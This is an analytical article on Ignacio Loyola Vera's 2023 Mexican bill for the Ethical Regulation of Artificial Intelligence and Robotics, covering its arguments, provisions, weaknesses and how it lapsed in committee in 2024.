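# Mexico's 2023 bill for the Ethical Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics

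## Where the bill came from and the case made for it

The Law for the Ethical Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (*Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*) was a bill that Ignacio Loyola Vera, a federal deputy of the centre-right National Action Party (PAN), introduced in Mexico's Congress in May 2023. Its nineteen articles would have subjected the development and use of AI and robotics in Mexico to ethical principles and created a national ethics council to monitor compliance. *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética* (Mendoza Becerril and Silva López, 2024) describes it as the first bill to address the use of AI in Mexico. It did not become law. The science committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, still listed it as pending in its closing report of July 2024 (Cámara de Diputados, *Informe final*, 2024).

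Loyola Vera represented the third district of Querétaro, a state in central Mexico, in the LXV Legislature (2021–2024). In the biography he supplied for the OECD's *Ignacio Loyola* page, he describes himself as an agronomist and the state's first PAN governor, from 1997 to 2003. He was secretary of the Chamber's energy committee and an ordinary member of its science committee, and *Tercer informe de actividades* (Loyola Vera, 2024) also counts his attendance at budget committee meetings. He therefore had a seat on both committees responsible for considering his bill, science and budget, though he belonged to the opposition to the governing party, Morena.

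### How a federal bill moves, and where this one entered

In Mexico, deputies, senators, the president and the state legislatures can introduce federal bills. The presiding board of the chamber that receives a bill sends it to a committee and sometimes asks a second committee for an opinion. The first committee then drafts a report (*dictamen*) recommending that the chamber approve, amend or reject the bill, and the full chamber normally votes only once it has that report. If the chamber approves the bill, the other chamber goes through the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the changes go back to the first. Once both agree, the president can return the bill with objections or publish it in the *Diario Oficial de la Federación*, the federal government's gazette.

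A bill on hybrid and electric vehicles shows how long the legislative process can be. It had already passed the Senate when it reached the Chamber of Deputies' climate committee in September 2023 (Cámara de Diputados, 2024). The deputies approved it in March 2024 with 423 votes, and it then had to return to the Senate under Article 72 of the Constitution.

Loyola Vera's bill got as far as committee. His *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* is dated 23 May 2023 and cites the right of deputies to propose laws under Article 71. He presented it on 24 May. According to a 28 May press bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados (2023), the bill went to the science committee, with the budget committee to give an opinion, and PAN's other deputies had also signed it. The Chamber's gazette published the bill on 29 May.

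The bill came from a deputy and was signed at San Lázaro, the seat of the Chamber of Deputies, but its text also appears in the Senate's gazette. This is probably because of the congressional recess. The spring session ends on 30 April, and a Permanent Commission of deputies and senators then handles a reduced amount of business until Congress returns. Legislators can present bills to the Commission, and they presented nine at one sitting in January 2023, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Legisladoras y legisladores presentaron nueve iniciativas ante el Pleno* (2023). In May 2023, the Commission was sending papers to the Chamber's committees (Cámara de Diputados, 2023).

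The Permanent Commission meets in the Chamber's building during the first recess of the legislative year and in the Senate's during the second. The Chamber's *Diario de los Debates* (Cámara de Diputados, 2023) therefore covers the January sittings, while bills from the summer recess are in the Senate's files. A July 2023 bill by another PAN deputy, *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto que reforma y adiciona diversas disposiciones* (Gómez Cárdenas, 2023), is in the same Senate series. The science committee recorded when Loyola Vera presented his bill but not where, so it is only an inference, though a fairly safe one, that he presented it to the Permanent Commission.

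Mendoza Becerril and Silva López give a different date for the bill, 30 March 2023, and some of the articles they describe do not match the official text. They may have worked from an earlier draft. One existed by then, because a legal opinion on the proposal dates from 8 March. Loyola Vera's official text is also out of date in places. It gives a council seat to Conacyt, the national science council, which a new science law published on 8 May had already replaced with a body of a different name.

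### The explanatory memorandum and its sources

A Mexican bill opens with an *exposición de motivos*, an explanatory memorandum in which the sponsor argues for the bill but which has no legal force. The memorandum for this bill is the fullest statement of why Loyola Vera thought Mexico needed the law, and he drew much of it from other people's work.

The legal and policy history comes largely from an opinion of 8 March that Mónica Vargas Jiménez and Nallely Pérez Barceló wrote for the Fundación Miguel Estrada Iturbide, which advises PAN's deputies on legislation. Several pages reproduce a May 2020 article by the law professor Israel Cedillo Lazcano, published by the Supreme Court's Centre for Constitutional Studies. The memorandum also draws on an interview of 15 February 2023 with Rodolfo Loyola of Proyecto Flamingo in Querétaro, an audiovisual work on the history of AI since the beginnings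 of civilisation. Loyola supplied the memorandum's starkest line, that the machine will displace man and that no legal means of stopping it yet exists. The Chamber's press office repeated the line in its bulletin without naming him.

Loyola Vera took his account of what AI is and does from the Spanish Academy's dictionary and a popular 2018 book by Lasse Rouhiainen. His list of fast-growing applications, which includes image recognition, predictive maintenance, trading algorithms and the distribution of content on social media, was fair for 2018. But he wrote half a year after the release of ChatGPT and mentions neither it nor generative AI. Six weeks later, Gómez Cárdenas put generative AI in the title of her bill on violence against women.

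### The argument, step by step

Mexico's Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, and the list does not name AI. Loyola Vera argues that Congress may still legislate on AI as an information and communication technology, because AI runs algorithms and mathematical models over large quantities of data to reach decisions. Article 6 requires the state to guarantee access to these technologies, and section XVII of Article 73 lets Congress pass laws on them. Both provisions got their present wording from a telecommunications reform of June 2013, which Mendoza Becerril (2025), in *Cinco décadas de reformas legislativas en tecnología en México*, describes as an effort to promote competition and access.

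This argument mostly holds for AI. Section XVII covers information technologies in general terms, and AI software fits any ordinary reading of the phrase, even though nobody was thinking of AI regulation in 2013. Article 6 adds little, since a right of access to a technology does not give Congress the power to restrict its use. The argument is weaker for robotics, because Loyola Vera offers no separate constitutional argument for it and a welding arm in a car plant is not obviously an information technology. At least one other deputy wanted a firmer constitutional basis for regulating AI and proposed adding an express power to Article 73 in May 2024, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024).

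Loyola Vera also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that a transitional article of the 2013 reform puts the president in charge of "universal digital inclusion policy", including digital government and the development of digital applications. He replies that existing laws barely address AI, which does not fully answer the objection. This matters little, because a presidential duty to run a policy does not remove Congress's power to pass laws on the same subject.

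He then says that Mexico lost an early lead in AI policy. According to the memorandum, a March 2018 report, *Hacia una Estrategia de IA en México*, made recommendations in five areas, including ethics and regulation. Enrique Zapata, then the government's director of open data, presented an AI strategy and said it made Mexico one of the first ten countries with clear measures to promote the technology. The government set up a subcommittee on AI that April, and Conacyt set up a research consortium in May. The president's digital strategy office also issued general principles and an impact-analysis guide for AI in the federal administration.

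After President Enrique Peña Nieto's term ended, his successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, kept the digital strategy office. But the office's March 2021 planning document focused on digital inclusion, free software, technological sovereignty and information security, and left out AI.

The argument in the memorandum is more careful than "Mexico had a strategy and dropped it." Loyola Vera calls the 2018 report a possible starting point for designing a national strategy, and he says that AI is missing from the 2021 document "at least" in explicit terms. His evidence indicates that the earlier government produced recommendations and some institutions in its last year in office, and that its successor did not take them up. That is a good reason to complain of neglect but a weaker reason for a statute, since a new strategy from the president's office would have filled the same gap.

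The international argument for the bill rests on UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In November 2021 its 193 member states approved a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance and calls on states to build legal frameworks that put people first. Loyola Vera notes that Mexico was the first Latin American country to join UNESCO, in 1946, and says it had done nothing to regulate AI "almost two years" after signing. He contrasts this with Colombia, which he calls a spearhead of AI regulation, though he cites no Colombian law.

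Loyola Vera is right that Mexico backed the Recommendation and had no AI law in May 2023. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López still found only bills late in 2024. But he overstates the Recommendation's force when he describes it as an agreement whose signatories committed to creating regulatory frameworks. A UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, and states do not sign or ratify it. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López describe it as guidance for member states. In the passage he quotes, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, says only that states are responsible for applying the text at their own level and that UNESCO will ask them to report on progress. Mexico was therefore eighteen months behind, not two years, on a text it had endorsed, but it had not breached an obligation.

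To show that the matter was urgent in Mexico, Loyola Vera cites a 2022 survey that IBM commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. In it, 31% of companies in Mexico reported using AI in their operations and another 43% were exploring it. Among IT professionals at companies already exploring or deploying AI, 68% said their firm had accelerated its investment or rollout over the previous two years. These figures deserve some caution because IBM sells AI to businesses. Loyola Vera also took them from a trade-press article and gives no sample size, so a reader cannot tell whether they describe Mexican firms in general or mainly the larger ones. He also uses them to show that the Covid-19 pandemic accelerated adoption, which a comparison of 2022 with 2021 cannot establish. The survey does support the more modest claim that many Mexican companies were using AI with no AI-specific law in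 place.

The final argument for the bill is urgency. In the memorandum, Loyola Vera reports that "some specialists", whom he does not name, think now is a good time to regulate and that it *could* be late if no framework is in place before AI use becomes general. In the press bulletin, this became an unqualified warning, in quotation marks, that by then it "will be too late".

He credits the idea to Cedillo, but the extract he reproduces is hardly about timing. Cedillo's subject is the rule of law, understood as a way of controlling power, and what machine learning does to it. Vendors offer these systems as neutral, he argues, when bias can enter by two routes. Designers can build their own values into the objective that the system pursues, in which case it works exactly as intended and may still produce an unlawful result. Or the training data can reflect the outlook of whoever assembled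 it, or fail to represent the people to whom the system will apply. His private-sector example is Amazon, whose recruiting software marginalised some applicants. For the public sector he turns to *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, where a defendant challenged a judge's use of a risk-scoring program at sentencing. (Loomis lost. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, so the case illustrates the worry better than it proves a violation.)

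On privacy, Cedillo argues that when many layers of companies are behind one "smart" product, it is hard to say who counts as responsible for personal data under Mexican law. Cedillo adds that consent means little when people accept standard contracts without reading them and connected devices then collect data almost continuously.

This is the most substantial material in the memorandum, but it fits poorly with the claim of a legal vacuum. Cedillo measures each harm against existing Mexican law, namely the constitutional ban on discrimination, the Federal Labour Law and the two data protection statutes. He complains that opaque systems make those rules hard to apply. This is a stronger argument for specific duties, such as disclosing how a system reaches its decisions or settling who is responsible for it, than for a general statement of ethics.

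Loyola Vera kept arguing for the bill after it went to committee. In October 2023, at a forum covered by the Cámara de Diputados (2023), he added an industrial argument, saying that Mexico had the talent to write its own code and patent the products. In April 2024 he took the bill to a meeting of the OECD's parliamentary network in Paris. By his own account, his central message there was to humanise AI by applying ethics when reviewing algorithms, so that competitive advantage would not weaken closeness, sensitivity and trust between people.

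In his long memorandum, Loyola Vera argues that Mexico should regulate AI but says almost nothing about why it should do so through the ethics council and official standards set out in the bill's articles. He does not mention the council or say what it would cost, although the budget committee was to give an opinion. Nor does he discuss the main alternative at the time, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for rules that grow stricter with the harm an AI system could do.

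## What the nineteen articles would have required

Loyola Vera's *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* has nineteen articles. Two cover aims and definitions, twelve cover the ethics council, and only the last five put duties on the companies, public bodies and researchers that build or use AI.

### Aims and definitions

Article 1 lists six aims. The law would set guidelines for public policy and encourage official standards (*Normas Oficiales Mexicanas*, the binding technical regulations that federal authorities issue). It would regulate the use of AI and robotics for governmental, economic, commercial, administrative, communications and financial purposes. It would create two institutions, the Mexican Council of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CMETIAR, "the Council") and a National Network of Statistics on the Use and Monitoring of AI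 and Robotics ("the Network"). It would also make the national statistics institute the country's central source of information on AI use.

In Article 2, Loyola Vera defines AI as the scientific discipline of creating computer programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. This dictionary definition works poorly in a statute because the later articles regulate the use of AI, and hospitals and banks use programs rather than the discipline of creating them. Read literally, it covers the work of computer scientists and misses most of the organisations the bill is meant to reach.

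A court would probably take "AI" to mean the programs that the discipline produces. The law would then cover even chess programs and tax calculators, because both perform logical operations that people can do in their heads, and Article 2 sets no threshold of complexity, autonomy or effect on people. The definition of robotics is similarly broad. It covers the use of computing to design and operate devices that replace people in specific tasks, so it applies to cash machines as well as surgical robots.

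Article 2 also has no terms for the people who build, sell or operate a system, though they often work for different firms. Suppose a Mexican lender rents a model that a foreign company trained abroad. The lender would have to comply with the law because it uses AI in Mexico. The foreign company chose the training data and is the only one able to fix the model, but it would probably have no obligations because the bill covers development only "within the national territory".

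### The Council

Article 3 describes the Council as a decentralised, non-profit body, autonomous in its decisions. It would have fourteen members:

| Seats | Whom the members would represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | The president of the Republic, who appoints someone with a suitable ethical and academic profile |
| 2 | The National Conference of Science and Technology |
| 2 | The public research system |
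| 1 | Conacyt |
| 1 | The National Human Rights Commission |
| 2 | Civil society |
| 2 | Private-sector organisations |
| 1 | The national statistics institute |
| 2 | Congress, preferably one senator and one deputy from the two science committees |

Ten of the fourteen seats go to public institutions. Loyola Vera specifies who makes the appointment only for the president's seat. That omission matters little for Conacyt or the human rights commission, which can each pick a delegate, but civil society and business have no single body to choose theirs. Article 2 describes the membership differently. It has the state, civil society, academia and the universities designate the members, and it does not mention business.

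All members must be Mexican citizens with ethical integrity and technical knowledge of AI and robotics. Article 5 also requires gender parity and the full inclusion of Indigenous and Afro-descendant peoples. These conditions are hard to meet when up to nine constituencies each choose one or two people and nobody coordinates the choices. The data protection authority and the banking supervisor have no seat, though much of the legal material in the memorandum is about personal data.

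Members serve for four years, a year longer than a federal deputy's term, and the bill has no rule for a deputy who leaves Congress before the four years are up. The members elect a president from among themselves for two years. The others become "honorary councillors" with a voice and a vote. The title suggests that they would be unpaid, but no article makes this clear.

The bill sets no quorum, required majority or casting vote, so a seven–seven split of the Council's fourteen votes would leave it without a decision. Article 6 expressly gives a vote only to the honorary councillors, so the president arguably has no vote, which would leave thirteen, but Loyola Vera seems unlikely to have meant this. The Council could fix most of these problems in its own rules of procedure. Article 2 defines a set of "ethical regulations" of the Council, but no later article mentions them or requires anyone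 to write them.

Under Article 7, the Council's main task would be to constantly monitor whether people follow "ethical protocols" in AI and robotics. The bill does not define these protocols or explain how they relate to official standards. The Council would also advise on those standards (Article 10) and set up a Technical Secretariat of Regulation (Article 12). The secretariat would have expert staff and organise the Council's decisions, but it would have no power to regulate.

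The bill gives the Council two reporting duties. Under Article 8, the Council publishes an annual report on its monitoring through channels that the president of the Republic provides. Under Article 14, it reports to the full Chamber of Deputies at least once a year and whenever the Chamber asks. One document might satisfy both duties. The Senate receives no report of its own, though it might have a member on the Council.

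At a forum in October 2023, Javier López Casarín, who chaired the Chamber's science committee, described the bill as creating a body to regulate and evaluate the ethical use of AI, according to the Cámara de Diputados. "Evaluate" is fair, but "regulate" overstates the powers of the Council, which could not issue a binding rule, order a company to change a system or impose a penalty.

The bill describes the Network in even less detail. Article 1 lists its creation among the law's purposes, but Article 11, which gives it a slightly different name, only has the Council oversee and promote its creation. The bill doesn't specify what the Network would count, how often it would publish or whether it would use the information that companies give the Council. The idea still has some merit, because Loyola Vera had to rely on an IBM survey for his own figures on AI use in Mexico, and an official series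 from the statistics institute would have given later legislators better data.

### Duties on companies and public bodies

Article 15 contains the most concrete obligation. Any public or private entity must give the Council information about its use of AI or robotics, and must comply with official ethics standards when it develops, creates or uses either technology in Mexico.

Article 17 sets principles for development, research and use. It would require people to act ethically, respect human rights, apply a gender perspective and avoid discrimination by ethnic origin, race, religion or social and economic conditions. This list is shorter than the one in Article 1 of the Constitution, which also names age, disability and sexual preference, among other grounds. The constitutional ban would still apply, so the shorter list would do victims little harm in court. It could matter more when officials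 draft a standard from the bill's list.

Article 18 is the only outright prohibition. It would bar public and private entities from misusing AI or robotics "for purposes of" social manipulation, discrimination or violation of the rule of law. The bill defines none of these three terms, and the purpose requirement narrows the ban considerably. The ban would cover a company that builds a tool in order to exclude Indigenous applicants, but arguably not one whose tool excludes them because of skewed training data, which is one of the two ways Cedillo says bias arises.

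None of the nineteen articles mentions social scoring or mass surveillance, although Loyola Vera cites UNESCO's opposition to both. Article 18 might apply to a government score that decides who receives a public service, if a court found the score discriminatory. It would be much harder to apply to a surveillance programme that Congress had authorised by law, because the government could reply that it was following the rule of law.

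### Leaving the rules to official standards

Article 19 puts the development, creation, research and use of AI under official standards, so nearly every concrete rule would have to come from a standard that did not yet exist. The article omits robotics, although Article 15 covers it.

Mexico makes such standards under the Quality Infrastructure Law of 2020. A federal ministry or agency with legal powers over the subject prepares a draft and takes it to a consultative committee, where officials, industry and academics can give their views. It publishes the draft in the *Diario Oficial* for sixty days of public comment, responds to the comments and publishes the final text, which becomes compulsory. Accredited bodies can assess whether a product or service conforms, and the authorities can inspect businesses and fine those that do not comply.

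This has advantages for AI because officials can write technical detail that legislators cannot, and can revise it without going back to Congress. A standard for lenders, for example, could require them to compare approval rates between groups and to investigate the model if the gap exceeds a set limit.

But the bill does very little to create such a standard. The law would "encourage" standards (Article 1), and the Council would guide and advise on them (Article 10). No article specifies which authority should issue them, what they should cover or when they are due. If no ministry issued any, none would be in breach, and companies would have a duty to comply with standards that did not exist. A ministry that did want to act would have only the broad principles of Article 17 to start from, and would have to turn "ethics" into something an inspector can measure.

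### A worked example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank in Mexico scores loan applications with a model it trained on past loans. Although nobody at the bank intended it, the model approves fewer people from municipalities where most residents speak an Indigenous language, even when their incomes and repayment records match those of other applicants.

The law plainly covers the bank's use of AI, since Article 1 mentions financial purposes. Article 15 requires the bank to give the Council information about that use, but does not specify what information, in what form, how often, or whether the bank can wait for a request. A letter stating that the bank uses AI to assess loan applications would arguably be enough. The bank would not clearly have to hand over approval rates by group, the source of its training data or the results of any tests, which the Council would need to find the problem.

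The bank would not have to tell applicants anything either, so an applicant the model rejects may never learn that a model was involved. If she suspects it, the bill gives her no way to complain to the Council and no right to an explanation or to request a human review. The Council could investigate on its own initiative, because Article 7 makes it responsible for constant review. But it has no power to enter premises or examine the model, and a bank that ignores its questions faces no penalty.

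If the Council found the pattern anyway, perhaps because a journalist or a former employee brought it the data, it would still have to identify a breach. It could not cite an official standard, because none exists yet. Article 18 would probably not apply, because the bank did not set out to discriminate. The Council's best argument would rest on Article 17, which bans discrimination by ethnic origin without mentioning purpose. But the bill never defines discrimination, and the bank would reply that it used postcodes and loan histories, not ethnicity.

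(Article 17 also rules out discrimination by economic conditions. Every credit score sorts people partly by their economic conditions, so a strict reading would make credit scoring itself unlawful. Loyola Vera can hardly have intended this, but nothing in the article separates a fair assessment of someone's ability to repay from an unfair one.)

Under Article 7, any breach must go to the "Mexican Council of Science, Technology and Innovation" for the corresponding sanctions. The bill neither creates nor defines a body with this name. It is not the ethics council, and the name differs from the one Article 2 gives for Conacyt. Loyola Vera may have meant Conacyt, but Conacyt handled research policy and funding, not sanctions.

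Whoever received the file would also have no sanction to apply, because the bill sets no fines, suspensions or other penalties and refers only to sanctions "according to law". Mexican courts require a statute to define both the offence and its punishment, for administrative as well as criminal penalties. The receiving body would therefore need another law that already punished the bank's conduct, and the bill does not identify one or send the case to the bank's own supervisor.

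The likely outcome is an entry in the Council's annual report. The publicity could embarrass the bank into changing its model, since its business depends on its reputation. But the rejected applicant would have to rely on existing laws, such as the constitutional ban on discrimination and her data protection rights, which Article 16 leaves intact.

The bank might also complain about confidentiality. Article 13 makes documents and other information from the Council's work public, within the limits of existing law, while Article 16 keeps the ordinary protections for personal data and for industrial and intellectual property. The bank's trade secrets would therefore have some protection. But the bill has no rule for marking a disclosure as confidential, restricting who on the Council can read it, or keeping a member away from a competitor's file. The Council has two seats for business, so a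 member could well come from a rival lender. A cautious bank would disclose as little as Article 15 allowed.

### Cost, timing and names

The bill would have applied the same duties to every system, whatever harm it could do. A bakery with a chatbot and a hospital with a diagnostic program would both have had to inform the Council, and the bill has no rule for which the Council should look at first. Later risk-based bills were meant to address this.

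The bill sets no budget for the Council, its secretariat or the Network, and does not assign their costs to an existing ministry. If about a third of Mexican companies used AI, as the IBM survey suggested, the secretariat would need a sizeable staff just to read their submissions.

The law would take effect the day after publication, and federal agencies would have ninety days to make the necessary adjustments, but the bill sets no separate deadline for appointing the Council. Companies would owe information to a body that did not yet exist unless the appointing institutions moved unusually fast.

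Like Conacyt, the statistics institute appears under an old name. Loyola Vera calls it the "National Institute of Statistics, Geography and Informatics", while the Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 4474* (2023) uses its current name, without "Informatics". Neither error would have caused much trouble, since readers would know which institution he meant and the committee could have corrected the names. The unidentified science council in Article 7 is a more serious problem because the whole process for imposing a sanction depends on it.

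### Two accounts of the same bill

Mendoza Becerril and Silva López describe several provisions of the bill that do not appear in the May text.

| Article | Mendoza Becerril and Silva López's account | Text of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bans AI for social scoring, control or mass surveillance | The Council's annual report |
| 9 | Makes developers and users responsible for a system's decisions and actions | Council members' duties under the Constitution |
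| 13 | Creates an ethics council to advise the government | Publication of the Council's documents |
| 16 and 17 | Penalties, including fines, suspension of activities and closure of premises | Existing legal protections stay in force; ethical principles |

A law with the provisions in the middle column would have banned the two practices that UNESCO opposes, and the bank in the example could have faced a fine. The two scholars also object that the bill leaves the structure of the ethics council undefined. That objection is hard to reconcile with the May text, which gives the council fourteen seats and fixed terms.

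Their bibliography cites a document with a different title, one that mentions AI but not robotics. The citation is dated San Lázaro, 30 March, and points to a file in the Interior Ministry's legislative database with 13 April in its name. Both dates match the Chamber's handling of another of Loyola Vera's bills, on social development. According to the Cámara de Diputados, that bill was on the agenda for 30 March and again on 13 April, when the presiding officers sent the day's initiatives to committee. An AI bill could have followed the same route.

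There was probably an earlier text, but it is uncertain whether it contained the bans and fines that the scholars describe. The May text is the one to use for the bill that the science committee received, since the Chamber's bulletin of 28 May describes a bill with the same title, three chapters, nineteen articles and two transitional provisions. The May text makes transparency a duty of the Council's members, and none of its articles makes anyone answerable for what an AI system decides.

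## Reception, committee work and the end of the bill

Loyola Vera's bill went to the science committee. His party, PAN, had seven of the committee's thirty-one seats, according to the final report that the Cámara de Diputados published in July 2024. Morena and its allies, the Green Party (PVEM) and the Labour Party (PT), had seventeen, and the chair, Javier López Casarín, belonged to PVEM. A favourable report would have needed votes from the governing coalition.

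The committee was willing to approve opposition bills. Of the bills sent to it alone, it approved eight between October 2021 and July 2024, including five from opposition deputies. Three of those five came from PAN, Loyola Vera's party. But all eight made limited changes to existing laws, such as enlarging Conacyt's governing board from thirteen to eighteen members, while Loyola Vera's bill proposed a new law and a new public body.

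### Press notice in May 2023

The early press notices mostly repeated the Chamber's bulletin. Vorágine's *Impulsa congresista iniciativa para expedir Ley de Regulación Ética* (2023) contains two paragraphs of the bulletin almost word for word, and Edomex al Día's *Impulsan iniciativa para expedir la Ley de Regulación Ética* (2023) opens with the bulletin's first paragraph. Independent reporting on the bill seems to have been scarce. Responses from industry associations, civil-society groups or international trackers of AI legislation are also hard to find.

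Most people who heard of the bill probably knew it through its sponsor's arguments for it. The Cámara de Diputados bulletin covers the bill's aims, the Council and the Network, and repeats the warning about acting too late. It does not mention that the bill sets no penalties and no budget, which a company or a rights group would have wanted to know first.

### The October 2023 forum

The committee discussed the subject publicly in October 2023 at a forum called "Towards a Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", with panels on education, cybersecurity and business. According to the Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 5253* (2023), López Casarín told the audience that the committee's report on Loyola Vera's bill was in progress. The bill does not appear to have advanced any further.

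According to the bulletin, only López Casarín and Loyola Vera discussed the bill itself. The other seventeen speakers talked about AI law in general or about AI in their own fields. Their remarks are evidence of what Mexican legislators, academics and lawyers wanted from an AI law, but not of support for or opposition to this bill. Their requests can still be compared with Loyola Vera's text.

Alejandra Lagunes and Kiyoshi Tsuru disagreed about timing. Lagunes, a senator from López Casarín's party, wanted Mexico to secure universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion, education, digital skills and the rule of law before it regulated AI. Taken literally, this would delay any AI law for many years. It also overlooks people who rarely go online but whose loan applications are still scored by a bank's model. Her point about the rule of law is a stronger objection to this bill, because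 a council without sanctions can achieve little where companies expect to ignore the law without consequences. Tsuru, a lawyer, wanted Congress to act immediately, though only after a thorough comparison of AI bills around the world, which Loyola Vera's memorandum does not contain.

David Morales González, a social scientist at the National Autonomous University (UNAM), also thought legislation urgent, but he wanted it to cover only the use of AI, not its development. Articles 17 and 19 of the bill apply the same ethical principles and official standards to research and development as to use, so the law would cover a university laboratory testing a model that nobody outside will ever use. Restricting the bill to use would have exempted researchers, but it would also have exempted a developer who sells a badly tested model to others.

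Hugo Rodríguez Reséndiz, an engineering professor at the Autonomous University of Querétaro, was the speaker closest to Loyola Vera on how strict the law should be. He wanted a framework that could adapt to new teaching methods rather than a punitive law. The bill fits that description fairly well, since its official standards are adaptable and it sets no penalties of its own. Rodríguez Reséndiz also asked for a dedicated budget for AI projects, especially at universities, and for mechanisms to protect copyright, but the bill provides no funding and leaves copyright to existing law.

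Ulises Cortés, who teaches AI at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, wanted legislators to start from human rights when they examined AI's harms and opportunities, and to involve marginalised groups, feminists and other parts of civil society. He also thought Mexico should legislate according to its own interests. Article 17 of the bill includes human rights and a gender perspective among its principles, and the Council has seats for civil society. Cortés's request goes further because he wanted these groups to help decide what the rules should be. Under the bill, marginalised groups would have had only the public comment period on each official standard and any influence they could gain through the Council.

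Isabel Dávara, a data protection lawyer, considered transparency and explainability essential to AI legislation. She meant disclosing what happens to people's data and how a system reaches its decisions. The bill gives people no right to an explanation of decisions that affect them. Claudia Del Pozo, who directs the Eon Institute, put checking data for bias ahead of transparency and explainability, and called for policies that protect people from unintended uses of AI. The bill's ban on purposeful misuse would probably not cover those uses.

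Some of the business speakers saw a need for regulation. The technology director of OTIF, a technology company, blamed poor cybersecurity on the lack of rules for emerging technologies, and a co-founder of the firm Relativity6 wanted AI legislation because cybercrime was growing more damaging. Pamela Villareal, who runs OTIF, disputed one of the fears behind the bill, that machines will displace people. She argued that AI gives workers management and administrative jobs in place of purely operational ones.

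### Still pending in July 2024

The committee adopted its final report nine months later, by thirteen votes. The report lists Loyola Vera's bill as "Pendiente" (pending). It lists twenty-nine bills that the Chamber sent to the committee alone, and their dates show that the committee's output fell sharply after his arrived.

| Bills sent to the science committee alone | Total | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Pending |
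|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented before Loyola Vera's | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Loyola Vera's and later bills | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

His bill was the oldest of the nine pending. The committee approved only one later bill, which updated the name of a ministry in the law on genetically modified organisms. A similar bill, to correct the name of the agriculture ministry in the same law, was still pending.

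Six of the nine pending bills concerned AI, and their sponsors came from five parties, including Morena and the Labour Party, so hostility to PAN cannot fully explain the delay. The committee also had more time to decide on older bills, which explains some of the contrast in the table, although fourteen months was a long wait for a text of nineteen articles. The committee may have wanted to deal with the AI bills together, since the other five arrived between December 2023 and April 2024, just after the forum, but this is a guess because its entry for the bill gives no reason.

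The committee could work quickly when the government wanted a law. It and the education committee received the president's bill for a general science law in December 2022, and the *Diario Oficial* published the law less than five months later. The Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 7003* (2024), on the meeting that adopted the final report, presents that law as the committee's main achievement.

At the same meeting, María Eugenia Hernández Pérez of Morena named legislation on cybersecurity and AI as the two big tasks left undone. Her party colleague Rocío Hernández Villanueva also listed AI regulation as unfinished, as she had at the forum. Juan Carlos Romero Hicks of PAN mentioned cybersecurity and new ethical questions. In the bulletin's account, none of them mentioned Loyola Vera's bill, although he sat on the committee and it had had his bill for over a year.

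The Chamber's rules do contain a remedy for bills that a committee neglects. The Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2025) reproduces the rules in force in February 2025, and they work as follows:

1. A committee has a fixed period in which to report on a bill, and it can ask for an extension.
2. If the period runs out, the committee loses its power to report.
3. The presiding board should then put the bill before the full chamber without a report.
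4. The bill needs a qualified majority, and if it falls short the Chamber treats it as rejected for good.

The same procedure probably applied to Loyola Vera's bill, yet it was still in committee after fourteen months. Using it would have done him little good. A qualified majority means two-thirds, which PAN could not reach without Morena, and losing the vote would have killed the bill at once. (In February 2025 Sergio Gutiérrez Luna, a Morena deputy, proposed abolishing this procedure for ordinary bills.)

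### How the bill lapsed

The bill's "pending" status was temporary because the LXV Legislature ended on 31 August 2024. What happened to it after that depends on a change the deputies made to their own rules while the bill was in committee.

Under the old rules, a bill could carry over to the next legislature. In October 2021 the presiding board returned six draft reports from the previous legislature to the LXV science committee under Article 288, and the committee approved all six that December. In March 2022 the committee received six more old bills under Article 287, for a report or an opinion.

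In December 2023, the deputies ended most carryover of unfinished bills from one legislature to the next. Under the Cámara de Diputados' *Decreto por el que se reforman y derogan diversas disposiciones del Reglamento* (2023), a bill that has no committee report when a legislature ends counts as rejected, and the Chamber archives it as "totally and definitively concluded". The Chamber now carries over only *minutas* (bills the other chamber has already passed) whose reporting deadline has not expired, and committee reports that have reached the presiding board and are waiting for a vote.

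Loyola Vera's bill had started in the Chamber of Deputies' own committee system, the Senate had never voted on it, and the report that López Casarín mentioned at the forum was still unfinished. The decree took effect on 23 December 2023 and has no exception for bills already in committee. On the plain wording of the rule, the bill lapsed on 31 August 2024 without a vote.

The president's bills faced a similar cut-off. In May, Reforma (2024) reported that his eighteen proposed constitutional reforms and two proposed changes to ordinary laws would go to the "dead archive" unless Morena and its allies approved committee reports on them. The next legislature could inherit the proposals only with those reports.

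One official statement seems to conflict with this. In June 2024 the chair of the committee on parliamentary rules said its members had approved giving unfinished business a chance in the next legislature, when some bills might succeed at "another political moment" (Cámara de Diputados, 2024). She may only have meant that new deputies could reintroduce old proposals. In any case, the committee could not by itself override a rule that the full chamber had adopted and published six months earlier.

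The next science committee's records support the stricter reading. That committee began work on 6 November 2024 under a new chair, Eruviel Ávila Villegas, and the Cámara de Diputados' *Primer Informe Semestral de Actividades* (2025) covers its work up to February 2025. The report lists two bills, and neither is Loyola Vera's or one of the other eight that the previous committee had left pending.

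The older of the two bills on the new committee's list is an AI bill that Mario Alberto Rodríguez Carrillo, of the Citizens' Movement party, presented on 24 July 2024, in the last weeks of the old legislature. It had no committee report either, so under the rule it should also have lapsed. It may have survived because the gazette published it on 2 August, after the old committee had finished its final report. The new committee's statistics show only one bill received, although its list has two, so the formal status of Rodríguez Carrillo's bill is unclear. His earlier AI bill, from January 2024, is not on the list, and neither are the other bills from the old legislature.

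The new committee also received a request from the Coahuila state congress, initiated by PAN deputies there, for information on federal progress towards regulating AI. In response, it asked the Chamber's research centre for a study and proposed inviting the Coahuila deputies to an event on AI.

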